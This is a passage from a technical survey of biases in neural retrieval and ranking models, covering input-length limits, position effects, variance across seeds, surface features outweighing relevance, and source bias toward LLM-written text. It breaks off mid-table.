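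The most likely cause is the way the two versions handled long articles. BERT can process at most 512 tokens at once, and the average CNN/Daily Mail article has 781. The preprint does not explain what happened to the excess, but the usual solution is truncation, which drops everything after the limit. For the 2022 article, MacAvaney and colleagues used a method from MacAvaney, Yates and colleagues (2019), in *CEDR*, that splits a long document into passages of about equal length and runs BERT on each one together with the query. (EPIC processes the passages without the query.)

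EPIC and VBERT then combine the passages differently. For each vocabulary item, EPIC computes a value at every position in the text and keeps only the highest (MacAvaney, Nardini and colleagues, *Expansion via Prediction of Importance with Contextualization*, 2020). It multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents the quality of the text. According to the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), CEDR joins the token vectors from all the passages into one sequence. EPIC can therefore take its maximum over the whole article.

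Suppose the highest value for a title word is 2.3 in the summary, 2.0 in the first 500 tokens of the article and 2.6 in the rest. The summary scores higher if the article is truncated, because the article then gets 2.0, but the article scores higher if its passages are combined, because it then gets 2.6. Adding text can raise EPIC's score but never lower it, as long as the quality factor and the values in the first part stay the same.

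VBERT averages the passages' output vectors and applies a linear function to the result, so the article's score is the average of the passage scores. If the first passage scores 3.0 and the second 1.0, the article scores 2.0, less than the first passage alone. Combining passages can therefore raise an article's score with EPIC and lower it with VBERT. VBERT's CNN score did not change, perhaps because the preprint already combined passages for that model.

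Other settings also changed between the versions, including the rankings used to set δ. But changing this threshold alone can't have reversed the preference. Raising δ turns some positive and negative effects into zeros, and lowering it does the opposite, so the shares of positive and negative effects can't move in opposite directions. In Daily Mail, the positive share fell from at least 52% to at most 4%, while the negative share rose from at most 24% to at least 93%.

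MacAvaney and colleagues may also have used a newly trained copy of EPIC for the article. In another test, they added an irrelevant sentence to short passages. EPIC's score in favour of the longer version was +0.46 in the preprint and +0.11 in the article, while VBERT's hardly changed (+0.24 and +0.26). Splitting can't explain the change in EPIC's score, because the passages average about 73 words and nearly all of them fit within BERT's limit.

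However, the 2022 copy of EPIC gains less from added text, which should have moved its scores towards the summaries, but they moved towards the articles. The change was also smallest for XSum, where many articles are short enough to need no splitting. Both results suggest that combining passages caused the change, but MacAvaney and colleagues did not isolate the cause. A tester could do so by running both copies of EPIC on the same pairs, once with truncated articles and once with combined passages.

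Input limits also make it harder to compare models. MacAvaney and colleagues mention combining passages only for VBERT and EPIC. If ANCE, ColBERT or SBERT truncated the articles, their scores compare the summary with only the beginning of the article, which in news is often a summary itself.

### Length by itself

MacAvaney and colleagues tested length separately by pairing equally relevant passages of different lengths from TREC Deep Learning 2019. In this test, a positive score means a preference for the longer passage. The six neural models trained on MS MARCO score between −0.08 and +0.01, and BM25 scores −0.05. EPIC has the strongest preference for shorter passages among the six, yet in the 2022 summary test it has the strongest preference for full articles.

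Length matters more on ANTIQUE, whose questions call for explanations. ANCE scores +0.23 and EPIC +0.22 in favour of longer answers, while VBERT scores −0.07. These preferences are still far weaker than those for full articles in Daily Mail.

Yet the small effects on TREC passages do not rule out a large effect of length in the summary test. Two randomly chosen MS MARCO passages typically differ in length by about 30 words, whereas a CNN article is about 700 words longer than its summary. A model that is insensitive to a 30-word difference could still be very sensitive to a 700-word one, especially if it was trained only on passages.

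The content of the added text also matters. An irrelevant sentence at the end of a passage raised the scores of all six models, with pair scores from +0.11 to +0.39. Adding likely search queries generated by DocT5Query lowered them, with pair scores from −0.22 to −0.63, although these queries contain more relevant words. If length were the main influence, both additions would have moved the scores in the same direction.

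### Where the key facts appear

News articles usually put the most important information first. See and colleagues found that their summarising software produced better summaries from the first 400 tokens of an article than from the first 800. Using the article's first three sentences as the summary scored even higher on their main measures.

A ranking model that gives most weight to the beginning of a text would therefore get much the same information from a CNN article as from its summary. In XSum, the article's most informative sentence is missing, so the same model would give most weight to a vague reference to "the incident". This could help explain why every model's preference for summaries is strongest in XSum. The overlap between the summary and the start of the article rises from 16 in XSum to 29 in CNN and 41 in Daily Mail, and the models' scores fall in the same order. But the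 summaries also get longer in that order, and BM25 shows the same pattern although it ignores position, so position can only be part of the explanation.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* that position matters in long texts. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, then repeated this with the articles in different orders. Using mGTE and jina-v3, two embedding models that accept up to 8,192 tokens, they measured how similar the document's vector was to the vector of each article on its own. Each article appeared in every position, so differences in content could not explain the results.

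Both models represented the first article best and usually represented the second and third worst. This bias was weaker in English and Chinese than in the other four languages. In mGTE, the token that produces the document's vector gave more attention to the first 128 tokens than to any later block of that size. In a news article, 128 tokens would cover roughly the first four or five sentences. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which changes at the start of a text affected its vector more than the same changes in the middle or at the end.

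Models that read the query and a long document together can have a similar weakness. A later version of *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (2022) tested many such models on a dataset designed to counter the usual placement of relevant passages near the start. Many ranked no better than chance, including RankGPT, which prompts a large language model to order documents.

None of these experiments compares a summary with its article. They suggest that newer models may also favour an article with its key facts at the top over one with the same facts further down, even if both are the same length.

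### A cleaner design

A pair score from XSum or CNN/Daily Mail combines the effects of at least four differences:

- The article is 12 to 19 times as long as the summary.
- The summary and the article contain different numbers of the title's words, and in XSum the article has lost the sentence most likely to contain them.
- The summary begins with the key facts, while the article may give them first, later or not at all.
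- Some models process the whole article, while others may process only its beginning.

A tester could separate most of these effects with XSum, because the summary is a single sentence that can go back into the article at any position. The test should use only articles that fit within every model's input limit. For each article, the tester would prepare four texts:

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| A | the opening sentence alone |
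| B | another sentence from the article, with about the same length and the same title words |
| C | the complete article, as the BBC published it |
| D | the complete article with the opening sentence moved to the end |

Comparing A with B shows whether the model scores a sentence that sums up the story higher than one that gives a detail, with length and shared words held constant. Comparing A with C shows the effect of adding the rest of the article when both texts begin with the same sentence. BM25's score for the same pair indicates how much of this effect could come from word counts and length.

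C and D contain exactly the same words, so any difference in their scores must come from word order. BM25 should give a pair score of exactly zero, which is a useful check on the software. Moving the opening sentence also disrupts the text, because "the incident" now comes before any explanation of it. The tester could estimate the effect of this disruption by moving a less important sentence from the start of the body to the end.

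To measure the effect of input limits, the tester would repeat the comparison of A and C with longer articles, once with truncation and once with combined passages. The model and δ must stay the same.

The tester should use other queries besides the title, because the title closely resembles the opening sentence and does not show whether the reader wants the main point or the details. For the article about the accident, the queries could include "What happened on the beach near Lisbon?" and "Were the people in the plane hurt?" The opening sentence answers the first question, but only the full article answers the second. A model that scores the opening sentence higher for the second question is favouring a short text over one that contains the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues tested this choice directly.

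## Deciding whether a measured preference is reliance on a proxy

A model can have a pair score of +0.10 for fluent text without relying on fluency as a proxy for relevance. The score could come from chance in training, or from a difference in length that happens to accompany fluency. The preference could also be real but too weak to move a worse document above a better one, or it could be strong and exactly what users want.

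Four checks deal with these possibilities:

1. Is the result stable?
2. Does the model respond to the named property?
3. Does the preference displace relevance?
4. Is the preference unwanted?

This order saves work because there is little point in asking whether a preference harms anyone if a second copy of the same model doesn't have it.

### Is the result stable?

Every pair score depends on the threshold δ and on the random seed used to train the model. Varying the threshold takes little compute, because the model has already scored the texts and only the final arithmetic changes.

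MacAvaney and colleagues varied the threshold δ in all their tests, replacing the usual median gap with lower and higher percentiles of the same gaps. At low percentiles, where tiny differences count as preferences, the scores and the order of the models were sometimes unstable, for example for BM25 and DocT5Query on paraphrases. By the median, the order had generally settled, as had most scores, although a few kept changing. With a very large δ, almost every effect is 0, so all scores shrink towards zero.

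In the worked example with five invented pairs, the score is +0.60 with no threshold, +0.40 at δ = 0.20, +0.20 at δ = 0.30 and 0 at δ = 0.40. The sign never reverses, but a threshold slightly stricter than 0.30 removes the preference. Publishing only the +0.20 would omit the important fact that the preference depends on the threshold.

A result can survive this sweep and still be an accident of training. MacAvaney and colleagues ran every test on all five copies of VBERT and of EPIC, which differ only in their random seed. These are the average standard deviations between copies:

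| Kind of test | VBERT | EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and match | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Textual manipulation | 0.112 | 0.171 |
| Dataset transfer | 0.095 | 0.089 |

The least stable test removes stop words and punctuation. VBERT's score on it ranged from −0.33 to +0.31, although the threshold made little difference for any single copy. Each copy had a definite preference, but the direction varied between copies.

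Summaries from CNN gave a similar result. Scores for the five copies of VBERT ranged from −0.42, a clear preference for the full article, to +0.15, a mild preference for the summary. The published score of +0.16 is about the same as the highest of these, so it does not show that BERT cross-encoders prefer news summaries to full articles.

Measure-and-match tests may be more stable because they compare ordinary passages on relevance, length and word counts, which the training examples cover well. Those examples contain few passages without punctuation and no 700-word articles, so a model's scores for such texts depend more on chance. MacAvaney and colleagues did not test this explanation.

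VBERT's fluency score is +0.10, and there is no published standard deviation for the fluency test alone. If the average standard deviation of 0.095 applies, the score is only about one standard deviation from zero. The difference in score between two separately trained copies would then have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.095, or 0.134. Assuming a normal distribution, a newly trained VBERT would have roughly a 23% chance of favouring the learners' original sentences.

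The true chance of a reversal may be somewhat lower, because the average gives extra weight to very unstable tests. If the average covers all 16 sets of transfer pairs, the CNN summaries alone account for more than a third of VBERT's total variance. Leaving them out reduces the standard deviation to 0.078 and the chance of a reversal to about 18%.

The significance test does not account for variation between seeds. With 5,073 pairs, the error from sampling the pairs is at most about 0.014, or twice that if all four corrections of a sentence always have the same effect. The variation between seeds is three to seven times as large. A significant result is therefore evidence only about the copy tested, which may be enough for a company that uses that copy. The published T5, ANCE and ColBERT scores, for instance, describe specific, publicly released model files. A claim about a type of model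 requires testing several copies. If the standard deviation between copies is 0.095, an average of +0.10 would need six or seven copies to be significant at p < 0.05.

The preference for fluency is more secure for the group than for VBERT alone. All six neural models trained on MS MARCO have positive scores, with an average of +0.16. If each varies between seeds as much as VBERT does, the standard error of that average is about 0.04. (This treats the six as independent, but three of them start from the same version of BERT.)

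Other measurements also differ widely between seeds. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 copies of the dense retriever Contriever from 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their seeds. After they excluded one extreme outlier, the remaining copies had the same training error, but their accuracy on individual benchmarks varied widely. The copy that did best on Google questions did worst on financial ones. A tester therefore can't use training error to identify a representative copy.

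Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained language models with 100 seeds each on three text classification tasks. The standard deviation of the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.075 across seeds in 9 of 11 cases. Resampling the test items produced a standard deviation of about 0.015 or less. None of the tasks involved ranking. Yuan and Zobel also did not tune the models, so failed training runs may account for some of the variation.

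Some preferences do reappear. Yu and colleagues built position preferences into their training data, then drew new training sets with three different seeds for two of their models and found the same patterns each time. However, they kept the training seed fixed, so the result shows stability only across samples of data. A preference built in deliberately is also likely to be more stable than one that arises by accident.

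### Does the model respond to the named property?

A stable preference for corrected sentences could still be a response to something other than fluency. The paraphrase test gives a baseline for how much models react to wording in general. It uses 3,421 pairs of sentences from a Microsoft collection that annotators had labelled as having the same meaning. These are the shares of pairs in which the two scores differed by more than δ:

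| Model | Clearly different scores |
|---|---|
| SBERT | 94% |
| T5, base size | 91% |
| ANCE | 90% |
| WMD | 89% |
| T5, large size | 88% |
| ColBERT | 85% |
| VBERT | 82% |
| DocT5Query | 76% |
| EPIC | 65% |
| BM25 | 60% |
| LightGBM | 0% |

MacAvaney and colleagues attribute BM25's 60% to differences in length between the sentences. The neural models may also be responding partly to length, but most of them react more often than BM25.

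Evidence for a style preference must therefore come from the direction of the differences. If VBERT clearly favoured one version in 82% of correction pairs, as it does with paraphrases, its fluency score of +0.10 would mean that it favours the correction in 46% of pairs and the learner's original in 36%. The true shares are probably smaller, because most JFLEG corrections change less than a paraphrase does.

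Paraphrases can also help measure consistent side effects of the edit, which averaging does not remove. For length, the tester would label the longer sentence in each paraphrase pair as d₁ and calculate the pair score as usual. If corrections are usually longer than the originals, and paraphrases with the same difference in length score +0.08, then length would explain most of a fluency score of +0.10. The same procedure works for other measurable side effects, such as how common the words are. MacAvaney and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

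Comparing two models can also rule out an explanation. The simplicity test pairs 17,849 Wikipedia sentences with simpler versions written by crowd workers. BM25 scores +0.13 in favour of the simpler versions, probably because they are shorter. The larger T5 scores −0.13, favouring the originals. Whatever raised BM25's scores can't explain T5's opposite preference, although T5 could be responding to details that the simpler versions leave out.

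The factuality test isolates its property best because it changes only the answer. A program takes passages that answer real Google questions and replaces the correct answer with a false one of the same type and length, such as one person's name with another's. As expected, BM25 scores between −0.03 and +0.02 on all five types of answer. The larger T5 scores between +0.14 and +0.38 in favour of the true answer, and ColBERT between +0.04 and +0.26. MacAvaney and colleagues conclude that both models learned some facts, probably in pretraining, and use them to rank.

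However, WMD, which uses only one fixed vector per word, scores between +0.16 and +0.34. It must favour the true answers because their words are more closely associated with the question's words. T5 and ColBERT may be using the same kind of association, so even a pair that differs in a single name can leave the reason for a preference unclear.

### Does the preference displace relevance?

The two texts in a transfer pair are about equally relevant, so even a weak preference for one style can decide which scores higher. In a real ranking, breaking such a tie by style would do little harm to someone looking for information. The harm comes when the model ranks a less relevant document above a more relevant one because of style.

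A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a score has two parts:

R(q, d) = relevance + style bonus

The bonus is b for a polished text and 0 for a clumsy one. Model A has b = 0.4, Model B has b = 2.0, and both have a threshold of 0.3.

| Document | Relevance | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, clumsy | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Correct answer, polished | 5.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
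| Vague answer, polished | 3.5 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

A transfer test compares the two correct answers. Both models score the polished one higher by more than the threshold, so both get the maximum pair score of +1 on such pairs. But when the clumsy correct answer is compared with the polished vague one, Model A ranks the correct answer first and Model B ranks the vague one first. A model ranks the vague answer first when b exceeds the difference in relevance, which is 1.5 here.

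A tester can roughly estimate b from the average raw difference in the transfer pairs, then compare it with the average difference between relevant and non-relevant passages on a benchmark. If b is 0.4 and the relevance gap is usually about 3, style will only occasionally put a worse document first. This estimate assumes that scores are equally spread out on both kinds of text and that b is the same for all documents. The second assumption can fail badly. For example, VBERT reacts in opposite ways to missing stop words in relevant and non-relevant passages. A safer method is to use pairs in which relevance and the surface feature favour different texts.

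Fayyaz and colleagues built such pairs from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked facts. They kept only questions for which exactly one sentence contained both the name and the answer, so they could move or remove the answer by changing a single sentence.

They chose what to test after examining 60 retrieval errors. Long documents played a part in 33 of them, a missing answer in 19 and a different form of the name in 11. They then built six tests with 250 questions each:

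| Test | Text A | Text B | Contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | answer sentence first | answer sentence last | both |
| Brevity | answer sentence alone | answer sentence and other sentences from the article | both |
| Repetition | answer sentence and two others that repeat the name | answer sentence and two others without the name | both |
| Exact name | same form of the name as in the question | different form of the name | both |
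| Answer | first sentence has the name and the answer | first sentence has only the name | A |
| Decoy | name twice, then a sentence about it without the answer | answer sentence between two blocks of four unrelated sentences | B |

The first four tests measure how models break ties, and the dense retrievers favoured Text A in all of them. To compare the strength of these preferences, *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) ran the four tests on six retrievers with 200 pairs each. The average t-statistic, ignoring its sign, was 15.6 for brevity, about 9 for exact names, 5.3 for position and 5.2 for repetition. Dividing these by √200 gives about 1.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so the average difference was larger than the standard deviation of the differences only for brevity.

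The answer test measures whether including an answer changes the score when both texts have the same structure. Including the answer raised the score most in Dragon+ and Dragon-RoBERTa, two versions of a dense retriever. Contriever with no relevance training scored the text without the answer higher on average.

In the decoy test, the answer competes with several attractive surface features at once. Choosing at random would give 50%.

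| Model | Pairs in which the text with the answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 1 of 250 (0.4%) |
| RetroMAE | 1 of 250 (0.4%) |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 2 of 250 (0.8%) |
| Dragon-RoBERTa | 2 of 250 (0.8%) |
| Dragon+ | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| COCO-DR | 6 of 250 (2.4%) |
| ColBERT, version 2 | 19 of 250 (7.6%) |
| ReasonIR-8B | 20 of 250 (8.0%) |

Dragon+ responds to the answer when the texts are otherwise alike, but it scored the decoy higher in 247 of 250 pairs. Size alone does not prevent this, since ReasonIR-8B has eight billion parameters but did only slightly better than ColBERT.

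Fayyaz and colleagues also measured the effect on GPT-4o when it answers questions from a retrieved document. It was right 93.6% of the time with the text that contained the answer. With the decoy, it was about as accurate as with no document. When the decoy also included a sentence with a false answer, accuracy was 34% lower than with no document. Six retrievers scored this false text above the true one in at least 98.8% of pairs, but a retriever can recognise a false answer only if it learned the fact in training.

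The decoy test shows that surface features can outweigh relevance almost completely. It does not show how much any one feature contributes, because the decoy is shorter, repeats the name and gives it at the start. The text with the answer is also unusual because most of it is about an unrelated subject. A dense retriever with one vector per document has to represent all nine sentences together, but a search engine that splits documents into short passages might never score such a mixture.

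Fayyaz and colleagues report no BM25 result for these pairs, but the formula allows an estimate. In their example about the publisher of a video game, the decoy is about 15 words long and contains the three-word title three times. The text with the answer has perhaps 180 words and contains the title once. With the same settings as in the earlier BM25 example, each word of the title adds 1.89 to the decoy's score and 0.63 to the answer text's. The answer text gains another 0.63 because "published" matches "publisher". The totals are 5.7 for the decoy and 2.5 for the answer text, so BM25 would very probably fail too. The fault is not specific to neural models, but on these pairs they do no better than counting words.

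The decoy, which starts with the same title twice, is also not fluent, formal or a summary. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for style, but the answer test could be adapted by adding typical learners' errors to the sentence with the answer and leaving the sentence without it in fluent English. If Dragon+ still scored the answer higher, its preference for fluency would be weaker than its response to the answer. Repeating this with partial answers would show how small the difference in relevance has to be before Dragon+ scores the fluent sentence higher.

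Such a test should count how often the model chooses the better document and not rely on the t-statistic. When Goyal and colleagues had a language model reword the questions, the three retrievers they tested hardly improved on the decoy pairs, going from 0.0%, 0.8% and 2.0% correct to 0.0%, 0.8% and 3.6%. The correlation between the scores and the position of the answer more than quadrupled. Yet the average t-statistic in the four tie-breaking tests fell from 8.7 to 4.0, as if the bias had halved. Rewording had made the score differences more variable, which lowers t even if the average difference stays the same.

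Results on the decoy pairs improved when the language model wrote a passage that might answer the question and that passage was used as the search query. COCO-DR then chose the right text 20% of the time, and 26% after the language model was trained further on the article the pair came from. An ordinary search system could not use this extra training, because the article that holds the answer isn't known in advance.

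There is also evidence of displacement among ordinary documents. Valentini and colleagues measured how easily a retriever finds a document by averaging 1/rank over the queries for which the document is relevant, counting 0 when it ranks outside the top 100. If a document drops from first to second place for its only query, its score falls from 1 to 0.5. They took Wikipedia paragraphs that strongly resembled the documents annotators mark as relevant and matched each with a paragraph that lacked this strong resemblance but was otherwise similar. A language model then wrote queries for both.

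The three dense retrievers found the typical-looking paragraphs much more easily, while the gap for BM25 was much smaller. A paragraph drops in the ranking only if other documents move above it, so this preference probably does more than break ties between equally good texts. Some of the documents that moved above it may also have been relevant, and Valentini and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause. They also found no evidence that overall accuracy fell, so any loss affects a minority of documents.

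### Is the preference unwanted?

A preference may be justified even if it displaces other signs of relevance. MacAvaney and colleagues say that their tests describe models rather than evaluate them, because whether a preference is desirable depends on the application and even on the user. Someone checking the news on a phone may want the summary, while someone writing about the event needs the full article.

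Fluency can also be part of relevance. If relevance is how well a document meets a person's need, a text the person can't follow is less relevant than a readable one with the same facts, and a model that prefers the readable one is not relying on a proxy. This argument is strongest for badly garbled sentences and weak for a missing article or a wrong preposition, which rarely prevents anyone from understanding the answer.

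Search engines have long used signals of document quality that do not depend on the query. Valentini and colleagues give citations, links between web pages, readability and length as examples. Other researchers have used trained classifiers to remove low-quality passages from a collection, which saved storage and computing time with little loss of accuracy.

Probability theory supports the practice. Let R mean that document d is relevant to query q. By Bayes' rule,

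log [ P(R | q, d) / P(not R | q, d) ] = log [ P(q | R, d) / P(q | not R, d) ] + log [ P(R | d) / P(not R | d) ]

The left side is the log odds that the document is relevant. The first term on the right measures how well the query fits the document, and the second depends only on the document. A style bonus has the same form as this second term, so adding one can be correct, but it is a mistake if the bonus is the wrong size for the collection.

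Suppose that in a collection of web pages, a polished page has twice the odds of being relevant that a clumsy one has. If scores are log odds, the correct bonus for polish is log 2, or about 0.69. On a forum where clumsy answers are relevant just as often as polished ones, the correct bonus is zero. A model that learned the bonus on web pages and applies it to the forum will rank relevant but clumsy answers too low, without improving the ranking in any other way.

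Valentini and colleagues similarly see little wrong with such a signal when a retriever is used on the collection it was trained for, but consider it a risk in general-purpose retrievers. The web pages that resembled unmarked documents were often badly formatted or commercial, and ranking those low may well help users. On question-and-answer sites, the documents that resembled unmarked ones were practical step-by-step guides, which are more useful to someone with a broken tap than an explanation of plumbing.

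A preference can also help with one query and harm another. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) shows that a dense retriever may already encode an answer to the question and favour documents that contain it. This helps if the question has a single answer that the model has learned correctly, although people need a search engine least for such questions. If several answers are valid, the retriever may favour a well-known one over rarer or more recent ones. The preference for true answers in the factuality test could therefore be a disadvantage when the facts have changed.

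The main objection to rewarding style is that it is unfair to some writers. If a model penalizes learners' English heavily enough to outweigh relevance, a nurse's answer in imperfect English could rank below a better-written answer from someone who knows less about medicine. Searchers would also lose, because they would not see the nurse's answer. Goyal and colleagues raise a related concern that preferences for short texts and exact wording may disadvantage comprehensive sources in legal and medical searches.

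Measuring such unfairness requires more than a difference in outcomes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that their retrievers performed differently on questions about women and questions about men. The gap remained after they removed gender information from the vectors, so its cause was probably in the documents or the questions. Similarly, learners' answers could rank lower because they are shorter or less complete. Showing that style is responsible requires pairs with the same content, like those in JFLEG.

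Rewarding polish also gives writers a reason to work on polish instead of content. MacAvaney and colleagues warn of this kind of manipulation when discussing a different result, that adding an irrelevant sentence often raises a document's score. Polish used to be some evidence of care, because good prose took time. Language models can now correct anyone's grammar in seconds, so polish is weaker evidence that the writer also checked the facts, and the right bonus for it is probably smaller than when annotators labelled MS MARCO.

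A search company can settle part of the question by asking its users. It can show them two answers with the same content, one clumsy and one fluent, and ask which they would rather find first and by how much. It can then ask them to choose between the clumsy answer and a fluent but less complete one. If users choose the clumsy but more complete answer and the model ranks the fluent one first, the model gives fluency more weight than users do.

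## Finding where a preference comes from and reducing it

A developer whose model gives fluency more weight than users do needs to know where the extra weight comes from before trying to remove it. Nobody appears to have traced this for the fluency pairs in JFLEG, but researchers have studied a closely related preference, called source bias, in detail. A ranking model with source bias tends to score a machine-written passage above a human-written one with the same content.

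In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first reported that retrievers can prefer text written by a language model. They used the language model Llama 2 to rewrite every passage in SciFact, a collection for checking scientific claims, and NQ320K, a collection of passages that answer Google questions. When they ranked the originals and rewrites together, the dense retrievers they tested tended to put the rewrites first. In *Cocktail*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended this design to 16 datasets.

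### Measuring source bias

One common measure, Relative Δ, builds on NDCG, a score for ranking quality that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. The tester calculates NDCG twice for the same ranking, once counting only the human versions as relevant and once counting only the machine versions:

Relative Δ = (NDCG for human − NDCG for machine) / [½ · (NDCG for human + NDCG for machine)] × 100%

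In William Xion and Wolfgang Nejdl's *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, ANCE scores 15.3 on SciFact for the human versions and 24.7 for the machine versions when only the top result counts. Relative Δ is the difference, −9.4, divided by the mean, 20, which gives −47%. The scale runs from −200% to +200%, and negative values mean a preference for machine text. The paper prints the formula without the ½ needed for the mean but includes it in the calculations.

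Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, use a measure that ignores relevance and looks only at who wrote the top results:

ΔNDSR@5 = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

Here i runs over the first five positions, and sᵢ is +1 for a human passage and −1 for a machine one. The weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. If the two versions of each passage always rank next to each other, with the machine version first, the top five are machine, human, machine, human, machine, and ΔNDSR is −0.28. Dragon+ scores −0.083 on MS MARCO, which is the value it would get if about 65% of its rankings had this order and the rest had the reverse.

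### The case for perplexity

Dai and colleagues suggested that machine-written text has a more focused meaning and less noise, which makes it easier to match with a query. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *PERPLEXITY-TRAP*, proposed a more specific cause: dense retrievers reward text that a language model finds predictable. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

PPL(d) = exp[ −(1 / |d|) · Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ) ]

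If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/15, the text's perplexity is 15. Machine rewriting usually lowers perplexity. When Huang and colleagues measured it with Qwen3-8B, human passages in MS MARCO averaged 15.0 and their machine versions averaged 11.1. In FiQA, a set of financial questions and answers, the averages were 31.1 and 17.8.

Wang and colleagues first varied perplexity by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks less likely words. They had Llama 2 rewrite relevant documents from three datasets at six temperatures between 0 and 1. For each temperature, they calculated the average perplexity, using BERT to predict hidden words, and the average ANCE score. Higher temperatures gave less predictable text and lower scores. The correlation between the six pairs of averages was below −0.8 in every dataset.

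Three annotators also compared each of 360 rewrites with its original. In all but four cases, the majority judged the two equally relevant to the query. This makes a large change in content unlikely, but the annotators judged only relevance, so a rewrite could still have been shorter or clearer.

Small changes in meaning were still possible, so Wang and colleagues also used a two-stage regression, a method from economics for separating cause from correlation. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity only from its source, human or machine, so differences in topic between documents can't affect the prediction. The second stage relates the retriever's score to this predicted perplexity. The resulting coefficient, β₂, is the estimated change in score per unit of perplexity. It was significantly negative in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. The two positive estimates were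 not significant.

They also offer a mathematical reason for the effect. A dense retriever usually starts from a model that learned to predict hidden words, and relevance training then adjusts it. Let L₁ be the error in predicting words and L₂ the retrieval error, which falls as the score of a relevant document rises. Under certain conditions,

∂L₂ / ∂E = K ⊙ ∂L₁ / ∂E

where E holds the document's token vectors, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and every entry of K is positive. Any small change to a vector that makes the text more predictable to the model therefore also raises its relevance score.

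The conditions are strict. The average vectors of a query and its relevant document must point in exactly the same direction. After relevance training, the encoder must still be an exact inverse of the part that predicts words, and that part must have an idealised weight matrix. The retriever must also average its token vectors, but ANCE, the model in the main temperature experiment, uses the first token's vector.

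### Averages and single documents

Huang and colleagues also measured the correlation between perplexity and score, using about 57.6 million query-document pairs. For five dense retrievers, it was between −0.02 and −0.03, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

This does not contradict the −0.8. Single scores depend mostly on whether a document is about the right subject, and averaging over the same documents at every temperature removes nearly all of that variation. For averages,

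correlation = −b · s / √(b² · s² + σ² / n)

where b is the effect of one unit of perplexity on the score, s is the spread of the six average perplexities, σ is the random variation in score when a language model rewrites the same document, and n is the number of documents in each average. Take b = 0.03, s = 0.17 and σ = 0.1, all in standard deviations. With 1,000 documents per average, the correlation is −0.85. With one document per temperature, it is −0.05. A correlation between averages can therefore be strong however small the effect is, provided there are enough documents. (With only six points, the correlation must also be stronger than −0.81 to be significant at p < 0.05.)

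The weaker figure isn't a clean measure of the effect either, because it compares documents with different content. For example, if technical documents are both harder to predict and more often relevant, this would hide part of a real penalty. If the figure is accurate, the effect is very small. Machine versions of MS MARCO passages have a perplexity about 0.27 standard deviations lower than the human ones, which would change the score by 0.27 × 0.03 = 0.008 standard deviations. That would affect the order only when two versions otherwise score almost the same.

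### Whether rewriting works only through perplexity

The regression requires that rewriting affects the score through perplexity and in no other way. With just two sources, its two stages reduce to a single fraction:

β₂ = (average score of machine versions − average score of human versions) / (average perplexity of machine versions − average perplexity of human versions)

The denominator is negative because machine text is more predictable, so any retriever that scores machine text higher on average gets a negative β₂, whatever the reason for its preference.

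On TREC-COVID, a collection of biomedical papers, the perplexity gap is −0.41 on Wang and colleagues' scale and β₂ for TAS-B is −0.34, so the machine versions score about 0.14 higher. In *Cocktail*, the machine versions of that collection are also about 32 words shorter. Dividing the score difference by the length difference instead of the perplexity gap would give an "effect" of −0.004 per word, on the same evidence.

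Length affects the scores. Huang and colleagues used another language model, Qwen2.5, to write machine versions longer than the human originals. On MS MARCO, TAS-B's preference for machine text shrank from −0.121 to −0.042, and Dragon+'s shrank from −0.083 to −0.007. Most results across the five retrievers trained on relevance still favoured machine text, so length is not the whole cause. Other changes may also have contributed, since the new versions came from a different language model. But if length contributes at all, the regression attributes its effect to perplexity.

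Wang and colleagues' own figures are further evidence against the assumption that perplexity alone causes the score gap. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 reduced the perplexity gap from −0.41 to −0.38, while β₂ for their BERT retriever went from −2.29 to −2.46. Multiplying the perplexity gap by β₂ gives a score gap of 0.94 at temperature 0 and 0.93 at 0.6. If perplexity were the only cause, β₂ should have stayed the same and the score gap should have shrunk by about 7%, like the perplexity gap. This evidence is weak because the change in perplexity is small and the figures are rounded.

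The regression and the ranking can also give opposite results. On TREC-COVID, β₂ for ANCE is slightly positive, so the average machine version scored lower than the average human one. Yet Relative Δ for the top three results is −34%, a clear preference for machine text. Each question in that collection has hundreds of relevant documents, and the average over all of them may differ from the pattern in the top three.

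### What relevance training changes

If predictability alone raised scores, dense retrievers should favour machine text whatever they were trained on. Xion and Nejdl tested this with four retrievers that had learned from unlabelled or automatically generated data: Contriever, E5 and two versions of AugTriever. They measured source bias before training the retrievers on relevance labels and after several kinds of such training. The table shows Relative Δ for the top result. "Same collection" means the collection named in the first column.

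| Model and test set | No relevance training | MS MARCO | Same collection, human text | Same collection, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
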